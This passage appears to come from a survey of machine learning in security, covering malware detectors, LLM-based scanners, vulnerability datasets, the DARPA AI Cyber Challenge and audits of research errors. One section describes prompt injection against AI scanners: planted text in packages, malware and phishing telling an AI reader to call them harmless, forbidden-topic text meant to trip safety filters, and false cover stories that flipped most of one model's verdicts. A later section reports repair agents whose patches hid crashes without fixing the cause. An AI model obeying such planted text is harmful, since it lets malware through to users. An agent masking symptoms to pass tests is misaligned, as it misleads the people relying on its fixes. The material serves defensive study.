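New malware families explain only part of that decline. In the last test month, 15% of the malware samples came from families absent from the training data, and the static classifier missed 27% of those samples. It also missed 15% of the samples from families it had trained on, up from under 4% in the first test month. Familiar families made up about three-quarters of all the malware it missed in the last month.

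### The cost of a slow stage

Saul and colleagues describe Trident as much cheaper to maintain than a classifier that needs new labels every month. The saving in labels is small here, because the retrained classifier received labels for only 1% of each month's files, or about 66 files on average. Trident needs a sandbox report for every file, and each run can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, a month's files would take about 550 hours of sandbox time. Computer time is cheaper than analysts' time, though, and many companies run sandboxes anyway. Saul and colleagues don't report what the calls to Gemini cost.

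The usual way to reduce such costs is to put the slow stage last and send it only the difficult files. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured the effect of this design in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Their system, OBELISK, starts with 236 signatures and a list of known harmless files, continues with a tree-based classifier, and ends with Nebula, a small neural network that reads the first part of a behaviour report. OBELISK contains no LLM. Nebula has the same basic architecture as one, but it was trained only on malware data and can't follow instructions.

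The tree-based classifier gives each file a probability *p* of being malicious. The system passes the file if *p* ≤ δ and blocks it if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a cut-off. Files in between go first to an emulator, which imitates Windows and records what the program does, and then to Nebula. Emulation took about 8.1 seconds per file, compared with 0.26 seconds to extract the static features.

When the last stage received every file the earlier stages had not flagged, the average time was at least four seconds per file. Using two cut-offs reduced this to roughly a tenth. The version that trained fastest still caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The training data came from January 2022 and the test malware from April 2022, so the study can't show how well the system would keep working over time.

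The faster versions were easier to attack. A wide "harmless" zone in the middle stage lets an attacker skip the last stage by fooling only the classifier. In the fastest version, Nebula had also trained on only 3,373 reports, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Signatures stopped about 75% of attacks on the unfiltered version when the attacker didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did.

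An LLM at the end of a pipeline has the same weakness. In Trident, malware that matches no rule and gets past the static classifier never reaches Gemini. Even failed attacks can raise costs, because each disguised file that earlier stages can't classify confidently triggers the most expensive analysis.

### Whether general knowledge slows ageing

Saul and colleagues suggest that their rules kept working over time because an LLM uses general knowledge when writing them. In one sandbox dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malware. A classifier trained on that dataset would probably learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. An LLM is unlikely to write such a rule because its training text describes Spotify as a music service.

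Behavioural features alone don't explain the result. Neurlux, a neural network trained on the same sandbox reports, had a slightly higher F1 score than the rules for the first six months, then fell behind, while the rules' score stayed fairly steady.

Leakage from Gemini 3's training data could also explain the good results. The malware in BODMAS dates from 2019 and 2020, while the training text runs to January 2025. The model may have trained on articles about malware that appeared after September 2019. When it wrote rules from a 2019 program, it could have favoured behaviours that later malware also used, which a detector built in 2019 couldn't have done. Sorting the files by date doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, because the later information is already in the LLM.

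Saul and colleagues checked for leakage with almost 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same training cut-off, write rules from 4,307 of them and tested the rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% for the rules on BODMAS. This is good evidence that the LLM hadn't simply memorised the older malware.

The check provides weaker evidence about ageing, since the training and test malware both came from 2026. It also used the old harmless programs to filter the rules and had no new harmless programs to test them on, so the false-positive rate on current software is unknown. A better test would freeze the LLM and its rules, then run them for a year on files that appear after the LLM's training ended.

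Public test data don't necessarily leak into an LLM's training. Evertz and colleagues gave seven LLMs the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset of software vulnerabilities, and no model could reproduce the second half of any of them. But a model can learn useful facts from a text without being able to recite it, so this test can't rule out the subtler leakage that matters for Trident. An LLM's general knowledge probably does slow a detector's ageing, but nobody has measured by how much.

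### Text that the model takes as an instruction

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and the evidence as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably separates them. DREBIN treats a sentence inside an app as at most another string with a weight, so the sentence can change the app's score but not the detector's task.

Attackers have tried to mislead LLM-based detectors with planted text since at least 2024. A package uploaded that February to npm, a public library of JavaScript code, contained unused text telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025. Koi Security's scanner flagged the package because of the text. The Hacker News reported no case of an LLM approving the package, so the downloads aren't evidence that the text worked.

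In June 2025 somebody uploaded an unfinished piece of malware to VirusTotal. Its code included an instruction for any AI model analyzing it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the instruction on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and it did not work on either model.

Similar text has appeared in phishing emails. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes an August 2025 campaign whose emails may have contained hidden instructions for automated analysis tools. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* covers a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text meant to get the email classified as harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that nearly all the injections their email security company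 had been seeing had the same aim. A practitioner who had counted a few dozen cases in one week told IT Brew that they had not seen the technique work.

Some hidden text only looks like prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for instructions written in invisible characters, and the number of matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026. The matches were phishing emails that used the characters to get past ordinary filters. Sublime Security found phishing emails with hidden passages copied from real shop newsletters. The passages contain no instructions and are meant to make the message look harmless, much like the ordinary words that spammers added to junk mail twenty years ago.

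More recently, attackers have tried to stop the analysis altogether. In June 2026, malicious packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code, included text on forbidden subjects such as weapons, according to WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) and Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). Many LLM services have a separate safety filter that blocks such subjects. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that the filter can cut off the answer even if the model could have identified the malware. This can disrupt a poorly designed scanner that relies on the LLM first, but signatures and behavioural rules still work.

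Developers choose what a detector does when the LLM refuses to answer. In Trident's first test, Gemini's filter blocked three reports, all of them about malware, and counting these as malicious raised recall from 96.2% to 96.8%. WeLiveSecurity, the security news site of the antivirus company ESET, recommends further checks whenever an LLM gives no answer. That seems the best policy, because letting the file through would reward the attacker, while always blocking it would cause false alarms on, for example, legitimate software for biologists.

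### A false story works better than a command

The failed attempts so far were crude, so they are weak evidence that LLM detectors are safe. Choi and colleagues tested a more sophisticated attack on 50 malicious Windows programs. They added text that never runs to each program and measured the effect on the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified as malicious.

A coherent but false account of the program's purpose changed 30 of Gemini's 35 verdicts to harmless, while direct commands to the model changed none. The suspicious evidence was still visible, but Gemini treated the malware author's innocent explanation of it as fact. A defence that looks only for commands would therefore miss the attack.

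| Model | Called harmless | Called anything other than malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The two newer models were much more resistant, though a file rated "suspicious" instead of "malicious" can still move down an analyst's queue. The last column may exaggerate this effect for them. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts, so GPT and Claude may have rated some of them only suspicious even without the added text. On 40 malicious Linux programs, where the story was less plausible, Gemini rated 16 harmless and the other models rated none harmless.

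The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a more sceptical prompt, warning it that attackers control the text inside a file and that a program's claims about itself need checking. Of the 35 malicious programs, the number it judged harmless fell from 29 (one fewer than in the first test) to 15. This is a useful improvement for a few added sentences, but the model still missed 43% of the malware. The test included no harmless programs, so it could not show whether the prompt also caused more false alarms.

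Choi and colleagues recommend checking claims outside the LLM. If a file is labeled as coming from a certain company, ordinary software can check its digital signature and report to the LLM whether the label is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. They didn't test this. It should work well against false claims about a program's origin, but no signature can prove a program's purpose.

### Missing text, wording and new versions

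Every LLM has a context limit, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If an input is too long, the software may cut off the end. Evertz and colleagues counted the tokens in vulnerable functions from three public datasets. About 49% of the functions had more than 512 tokens, 29% more than 1,024 and 14% more than 2,048. Eight of the 15 papers they reviewed on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less. In one real case, the line with the programming mistake came after the first 512 tokens, so a model given only those tokens could not find it.

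Current LLMs can read far more than 2,048 tokens, so single functions are rarely too long for them, but whole programs still can be. This matters because a vulnerability may depend on code in another function. Selecting which evidence to show the model is better than cutting off the end of the input, but important evidence can still be left out. A detector should at least report when it has judged only part of an item, because otherwise users can't tell whether a "harmless" verdict covers the whole item.

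The wording of the prompt also affects the results, as Choi and colleagues' sceptical prompt showed. Rewording it can shift the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, as changing a threshold does, but the effect is harder to predict.

The balance can even change when the operator does nothing. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 on hateful social media posts, a task similar to spam detection:

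| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 88% | 62% |

The later versions applied a narrower definition of hate, so they flagged fewer posts. If a provider switched a company from the first version to the second, the company would miss 59% of hateful posts instead of 18%, and it might mistake the drop in alerts for an improvement.

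New versions can also be easier to manipulate. In another of their experiments, attacks designed to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on the next. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can have a similar effect. For one version of CodeLlama, an older open model, the success rate was 18% without compression and 70% with the strongest compression.

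Operators can often request a fixed version of a model, but only while the provider offers it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro while Saul and colleagues were running their experiments, so they wrote the 2026 rules with Gemini 3.1. The practical remedy is again a fixed, trusted test set, run regularly and before any planned change of model or prompt.

### What happens to the older problems

LLMs reduce the need for labels but don't remove it. Trident worked for a year with one month of labelled data, and the 7,006 harmless programs were essential for removing bad rules. LLMs also make alarms easier to understand, because an analyst can read which behaviour caused them, but the explanation may be wrong. Gemini produced a plausible explanation for flagging the harmless program that changed its proxy settings, and well-organised ones for passing disguised malware.

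The rarity of attacks is as much of a problem as before, because the 8.8% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all activity is harmless. Malware that hides from a sandbox also hides from an LLM that reads the sandbox report. Poisoning may become harder to check for, because LLMs train on internet text that anyone can write and that the security team usually can't inspect.

Prompt injection is the most serious added problem, and how much damage it can do depends on the LLM's role in the detector. If an LLM reads every file and has the final say, every attacker has a chance to influence the verdict. Trident's rules run without the LLM, so prompt injection in a new file can't stop them from matching. It could still influence the cases that Gemini decides, since sandbox reports contain file names and commands that the attacker chose. Saul and colleagues didn't test such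 attacks, but limiting the LLM's direct verdicts to disputed files is a sensible precaution and saves money.

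## Finding software vulnerabilities: from code classifiers to agents that test their findings

Whether a program is malware depends partly on its purpose, which no test can settle. A vulnerability is often easier to prove, because someone who suspects one can write an input that makes the program fail. Most early research on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning instead trained classifiers to label code as vulnerable or safe without running it, and ran into the same bad labels, shortcuts and leakage as in malware detection. More recent AI agents run the code to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real.

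### A neural network that reads snippets

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for mistakes in how programs handle buffers, which are fixed-size areas of memory. If a program copies 200 characters into a buffer meant for 100, the extra 100 overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program.

In *Dos and Don'ts*, Arp and colleagues tested VulDeePecker on its developers' dataset of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. They compared it with a linear support vector machine, the kind of model DREBIN uses. The linear model looked only at runs of up to three neighbouring tokens (words, numbers and symbols).

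| Model | Parameters | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Standard models, combined automatically | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |

VulDeePecker missed 18% of the vulnerable snippets and the linear model missed 4%, although the areas under their curves are almost equal. VulDeePecker processes tokens in order so that it can capture what the code does. The linear model uses almost none of that order and still did better, so VulDeePecker was probably just detecting tokens that tend to appear in vulnerable code.

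The dataset contains many spurious correlations. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of 32 characters and 96 of the 100 buffers of 1,024 characters are in safe snippets, though neither size makes real code safer. An explanation tool showed that VulDeePecker relied heavily on brackets and on numbers, many of which are buffer sizes. This evidence is indirect, because the preprocessing replaces each number with a placeholder such as `INT1`, so the network can't tell 32 from 1,024. The comparison with the linear model is more convincing.

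The preprocessing also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. Without the buffer's size or the missing code, even an expert sometimes couldn't tell whether the data fit. The label may be correct for the original program but impossible to work out from the snippet.

### Labels taken from repairs

Larger datasets take their labels from repairs. When developers fix a vulnerability, they record the changes in a commit. The dataset's creators then label the old version of every function in that commit as vulnerable and the new version as safe. (A function is a named block of code that other code can call.)

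But a commit often changes functions that were never vulnerable. For example, a developer may fix a buffer overflow by adding the buffer's size as an argument to the vulnerable function, and then every function that calls it has to change too.

Two teams manually checked samples of functions labelled vulnerable: Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, and Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. The table shows how many of these labels were correct. Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit.

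| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |

The teams checked only 50 to 100 functions per dataset and had to make judgement calls, so the exact figures are uncertain. Another audit, which Risse and colleagues cite, found about 80% of Devign's labels correct. But it included functions labelled safe, whose labels are correct more often, and it accepted a function as vulnerable if the function merely called a vulnerable one.

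The causes of wrong labels differ between datasets. In Devign, over half came from commits that didn't fix a vulnerability, because its creators had searched for commits by keyword. In BigVul, nearly half came from functions that had to change only because another function did.

Ding and colleagues also found leakage from training data into test data. Exact copies of training examples made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in another dataset, CVEfixes. BigVul contained some identical functions with opposite labels.

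The PrimeVul dataset was designed to avoid these problems. It labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only function changed in the commit that fixed the vulnerability, or if an expert's public description of the vulnerability supports the label. In the PrimeVul paper's checks, the first method was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. The dataset also excludes duplicates, and its test data dates from after its training data.

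StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 score of 68.26% on the BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Vulnerable functions make up 4.5% of BigVul and 3.0% of PrimeVul, so the difference in their frequency explains little of the drop. The datasets also differ in how they label functions, handle duplicates and use dates to split training and test data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered most.

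In a harder test, models had to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded in March 2024 that useful vulnerability detection with such models was a long way off. By the following year, AI systems were finding real vulnerabilities using a different method.

### A function without its callers

Risse and colleagues argue that the task itself is flawed and that better labels can't fix it. They found 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection at leading conferences and journals from 2020 to 2024, and 88% had a model judge each function in isolation.

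In TensorFlow Lite, software for running machine learning models on small devices, for example, one function splits data into equal pieces by dividing by the number of pieces. If other code calls it with zero, the program crashes. This can happen only if a caller doesn't check for zero first, and the classifier's input never includes the callers.

To find out how common this is, two researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of the three datasets in the table. They judged 151 to be actually vulnerable. For all 151, they needed information from outside the function to be sure, usually about its arguments or the functions it called.

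They also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. They succeeded with 82.

High scores on such a task are suspicious, so they trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
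| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

BigVul is the clearest case, because an F1 score of 0.86 from word counts is far too high for a task that supposedly requires understanding code. Devign is weaker evidence. About 48% of its functions are labelled vulnerable, so a detector that flags every function would score about 0.65, which is better than the word counts and almost as good as the best published method. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, so the published score there needs another explanation.

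A classifier can't be certain about a function in isolation, but it may still make a useful guess. A division with no check for zero is more likely to cause trouble than one with a check, just as permission to send text messages makes an app more suspicious without proving that it is malicious. The test with invented callers is also easy to pass, because almost any function will fail if it receives bad enough input. A function-level classifier could therefore still help to decide which code to inspect first, although its score on BigVul isn't evidence that it can.

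Risse and colleagues suggest that a model should instead produce a test case that demonstrates the vulnerability.

### Evidence from running the program

Programmers could already find such test cases automatically with a fuzzer, which runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs and records the ones that make it fail. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. Developers usually add a sanitizer, a set of checks that stops the program as soon as it makes an error such as writing outside a buffer. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system for repairing vulnerabilities, defines a "proof of vulnerability" as an input that triggers the flaw under a given harness.

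An AI agent can search for that input more deliberately:

1. It reads the code and picks a place that looks wrong.
2. It writes a short script that generates an input meant to reach that place.
3. It runs the program on the input, with a sanitizer switched on.
4. If nothing happens, it checks how far the input got and revises it, or passes it to a fuzzer to vary.
5. If the sanitizer reports a fault, the agent keeps the input as evidence.

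For the TensorFlow Lite function, the agent would have to find an input to the whole program that makes some caller pass zero. If a caller checks for zero, the attempt fails. The test runs the callers' code too, so nobody has to guess what it does.

The crash is also a label that anyone can reproduce by running the input again. It doesn't depend on a vote among antivirus engines or on which functions a commit happened to change. Shortcuts also stop working. An agent may suspect code for a poor reason, such as the size of a buffer, but the program won't crash unless something is really wrong.

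Testing also reduces the work that false alarms create for analysts. If only one in a hundred reported vulnerabilities were real, a classifier would be useless, but an agent could test all hundred and show an analyst only the one that crashes the program. The other 99 would use computing time instead of the analyst's attention.

Running suspected malware in a sandbox is a much less reliable way to label it, since the program may hide what it does and suspicious actions can be legitimate.

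### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of this approach was a competition run by the US agency DARPA. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in it, most of them newly written so that the language models couldn't have seen them in training.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%), up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task.

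The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25 in ten projects.

To measure how much of this needed AI, Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzers, without a language model, on each planted flaw under ideal conditions. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of 40 in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs). The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzers missed. Many of these required inputs that random changes rarely produce, such as correctly compressed data or a valid spreadsheet. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a script that produces valid inputs.

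In 15 of those 22 cases, the system's input also included a recent code change and the fact that the flaw appeared only after it. This narrows the search a lot, though *PatchIsland* notes that a change may expose an older flaw elsewhere. Developers could use an agent in the same way to check each change before accepting it.

The final ranking is a poor measure of which team was best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading systems.

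The systems were also hard to use after the competition. All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the code depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three high-severity ones.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

A system still needs judgement to dismiss a false alert, because an input that triggers a flaw proves the flaw exists, but no number of failed attempts proves it doesn't. The competition tested this by giving the systems 13 alerts from a code-checking tool, eight valid and five false. Trail of Bits confirmed an alert only if it matched a crash, and it answered one of the 13, correctly. Another team had a language model judge all 13, and it got ten right.

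The same problem affects repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the inputs that triggered the planted flaws to two simple repair agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Two experts then checked the patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent would stop an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of iterations. Others changed the program's behavior in ways its tests didn't cover. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were still wrong. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but a patch would still need more evidence than the disappearance of one crash.

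### Flaws that the test can't see

A test detects only the failures it checks for. One planted flaw was an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it. The usual memory sanitizer doesn't report integer overflows. Several teams had included a sanitizer that does, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid evidence of it.

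Better engineering can fix both cases. Flaws that break no general rule are harder to test for. Suppose an online shop lets customers read each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. This causes no crash or memory error, so a test can catch it only if somebody has written down who may read which order. An agent can then try to break that rule. Without a written rule, someone has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, so the label is again a matter of opinion.

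Nobody knows how many flaws an agent misses in real software, even when looking only for flaws that cause crashes. The systems in the final missed nine of 63, but those could be counted only because the organisers had planted them. One way to estimate how many flaws remain in real software is to compare independent searches. Suppose one search finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 30, with five still undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

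### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. In the more general flaw, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment left incomplete data, which PHP later treated as valid.

The security company Quarkslab came close to finding this flaw two years earlier, when it audited PHP by hand in 2024. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that they could reliably crash PHP in the same part of the code. They reported the crash as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could knock a site offline but not take it over.

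The crash correctly showed that a flaw existed but not how dangerous it was, partly because their test server used a common set-up that ends the damaged process immediately. Another common set-up keeps the process running with the corrupted data, which makes an attack possible. Kirov later found that using this other set-up, changing three characters of the test input and adding 923 characters of filler would have revealed the serious version.

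A PHP developer saw the first signs of the deeper problem while fixing one of Quarkslab's findings. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the developers thought an attack was possible in theory but knew of no way to carry it out. Every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. The same day, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause, and fixing it became the Foundation's top security priority. On 24 August the cloud security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranks the discovery among the most consequential that AI has made in security.

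The argument had continued while there was only a plausible suspicion, and a working attack ended it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaw before attackers did. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, since an attacker who had found the flaw would have kept quiet.

The following weeks also showed that a successful search gives little indication of which flaws remain. Researchers had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and several teams had been auditing it since the summer. Even so, another flaw that let attackers run code became public two days after the October release (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). In November PHP released fixes for seven critical vulnerabilities, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*,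 2026).

### The people who check the reports

AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write, but not every reporter tests the claim first. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). If each published vulnerability came from one report, about 12% of these 121 reports led to a published vulnerability. This understates the reports' precision, because some of the duplicates also described real flaws.

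The team spends as long ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce as it does confirming a real bug. Some crashes reproduce only when PHP runs in a way that no real website would use. The team's written policy doesn't count these, or several other kinds of bug, as vulnerabilities, so a person still has to decide whether a genuine crash qualifies. Many bugs that don't qualify are still worth fixing. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, says that fixing them makes PHP sturdier and prevents later reports about the same weakness.

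Daubois asks reporters to reproduce the problem, send the smallest script that triggers it, and explain what an attacker would gain. This moves most of the checking to the person or agent making the claim. The PHP team also uses an OpenAI model to test whether the claimed damage is real and to group reports with the same cause. People still make every decision and write or review every patch, and the team has a backlog.

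## Whether research practice has improved

Researchers have known about most of the testing errors in this field for years. Pendlebury and colleagues published rules for time-ordered tests in 2018, and Arp and colleagues followed in 2020 with a list of ten common errors and advice on avoiding them. Several teams have since counted the errors in published papers, and every audit found many. These counts are better evidence that the errors are common than of whether they are becoming more or less common.

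### Thirty papers, ten errors

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. They chose the papers as representative examples, not at random. The topics ranged from malware detection to game bots, and one of the 30 was Arp's own paper on DREBIN.

Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third who could settle disputes. They marked each error as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text. They counted an error as not present if the paper had corrected for it or narrowed its claims to allow for it. The reviewers refined their definitions twice and redid all the finished reviews each time. Their agreement before settling disputes was 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

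Every paper had at least three of the ten errors. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and leakage in 73%. Testing only in a laboratory, using unsuitable performance measures, and making poor assumptions about attackers each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances of the errors.

These percentages measure how common the errors are, not how much they affect a paper's results. An error that raises a score by half a point counts the same as one that raises it by 40 points. Some errors may also have gone uncounted, because a paper that doesn't explain how it split its data is counted as "unclear".

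### What the papers' authors thought

Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 authors from the 30 papers and received 49 replies, which covered 13 papers. All the respondents accepted that their paper might have at least one of the errors, and they recognised 2.77 on average.

Most respondents thought that laboratory-only tests (92%), the base-rate fallacy (77%), unsuitable performance measures (69%) and sampling bias (69%) were frequent in security papers. They thought far fewer errors were easy to avoid. Unsuitable measures and tuning a model's settings on the test data were each easy to avoid according to 62%, and the base-rate fallacy according to 46%. On leakage, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed, which Arp and colleagues take as a sign that researchers need a clearer definition of it.

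The reviewers found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers, far fewer than the respondents' impression of the field would suggest. But the respondents were judging security papers in general, while the 30 reviewed papers came from the most selective conferences. Researchers who disliked the audit may also have been less likely to reply.

### Audits of newer methods

Evertz and colleagues searched four security and four software engineering conferences for every paper from 2023 and 2024 that depended on an LLM, and found 72. Fifteen researchers reviewed them, two to a paper, without seeing each other's first verdicts. A larger group had to settle only 25 of the 648 ratings, but the average agreement score was a moderate 0.55.

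The nine errors were either specific to LLMs or more serious with them. The most common was failing to identify the exact version of the model. This error was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in nine more, and none of those 62 papers mentioned it. Papers that used LLMs to find or repair vulnerabilities had the most errors on average.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, audited 66 papers on systems that learn by trial and error, such as programs that defend a network by themselves. They started with 1,603 papers and kept the relevant ones that had appeared in a well-ranked conference or journal, or that other researchers cited more than ten times a year. Two reviewers rated each paper, with an agreement score of 0.712, and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

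A review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security checked for 11 errors and found an average of 5.8 per paper. Of these papers, 39 did not fully describe the learning task. A reinforcement learning system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward, so with a badly designed reward, a program meant to protect a network might learn to lock every user's account. Readers can't spot such a flaw if the paper doesn't fully define the reward.

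| Audit | Papers | Years covered | Errors checked | Fewest errors in a paper | Share of errors discussed |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arp and colleagues | 30 | about ten years | 10 | 3 | 22% |
| Evertz and colleagues | 72 | 2023–2024 | 9 | 1 | 15.7% |
| McFadden and colleagues | 66 | 2018–2025 | 11 | 2 | not given |

### Why the audits don't show a trend

The audits looked for different errors, so the table does not show that papers improved from three errors to one or became less open about them. Only three of Evertz and colleagues' nine errors (wrong labels, leakage and shortcuts) have close counterparts among Arp and colleagues' ten. Another of the nine, failing to name the version of an LLM, could not have occurred in a paper from 2014.

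The two studies also used different thresholds for counting an error. Evertz and colleagues added a category for likely errors that they couldn't prove. Leakage affected 65% of the papers they reviewed if those cases are included, and 28% if they aren't. Arp and colleagues' figure was 73%, so leakage has either hardly changed or fallen by more than half, depending on the threshold.

The leakage has also changed. In the older papers, it was usually an avoidable mistake in handling the data. In many of the LLM papers, it would have happened during the model's original training, which the researchers couldn't check. This uncertainty also makes it hard to compare the shares of errors that the papers discussed, because the total behind Evertz and colleagues' 15.7% includes likely cases.

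Measuring a trend would require applying the same criteria to a random sample of papers from each year. Software might make that practical. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks a paper's text for the errors Arp and colleagues described, and report an F1 score above 92% for seven of them. But they had only the same 30 papers to develop and test it on. A high score is also weak evidence that the tool can detect the most common errors. If 90% of papers have sampling bias, a tool that reports it in every paper gets an F1 score of about 95%.

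### More papers share their code

Researchers now publish their code far more often, which is the clearest sign of change. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked 2,009 papers on all security topics at four conferences. They used the same criteria for every year, so their figures show a trend.

| Year | Papers with code | Papers whose code ran |
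|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 2017 | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| 2020 | 39.9% | 13.0% |
| 2023 | 50.2% | 21.0% |

The last column probably makes the improvement look larger than it is, because old code has had more time to stop working. But the rise in published code is too large to explain that way.

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covered 744 machine learning papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Code was available for 298 of them. Of that code, about 44% ran and 20% gave results within 5% of the published ones, which is roughly 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

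The other 92% aren't necessarily wrong, because the team gave up on code that still didn't run after an hour of repairs and limited training to ten hours, even for models that need months. The most common obstacle was software packages that had changed or disappeared. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, a security research institute at the University of Florida, adds that exact reproduction can be impossible in fields that change over time. For example, an experiment can't be repeated exactly if it used an LLM that has since been withdrawn.

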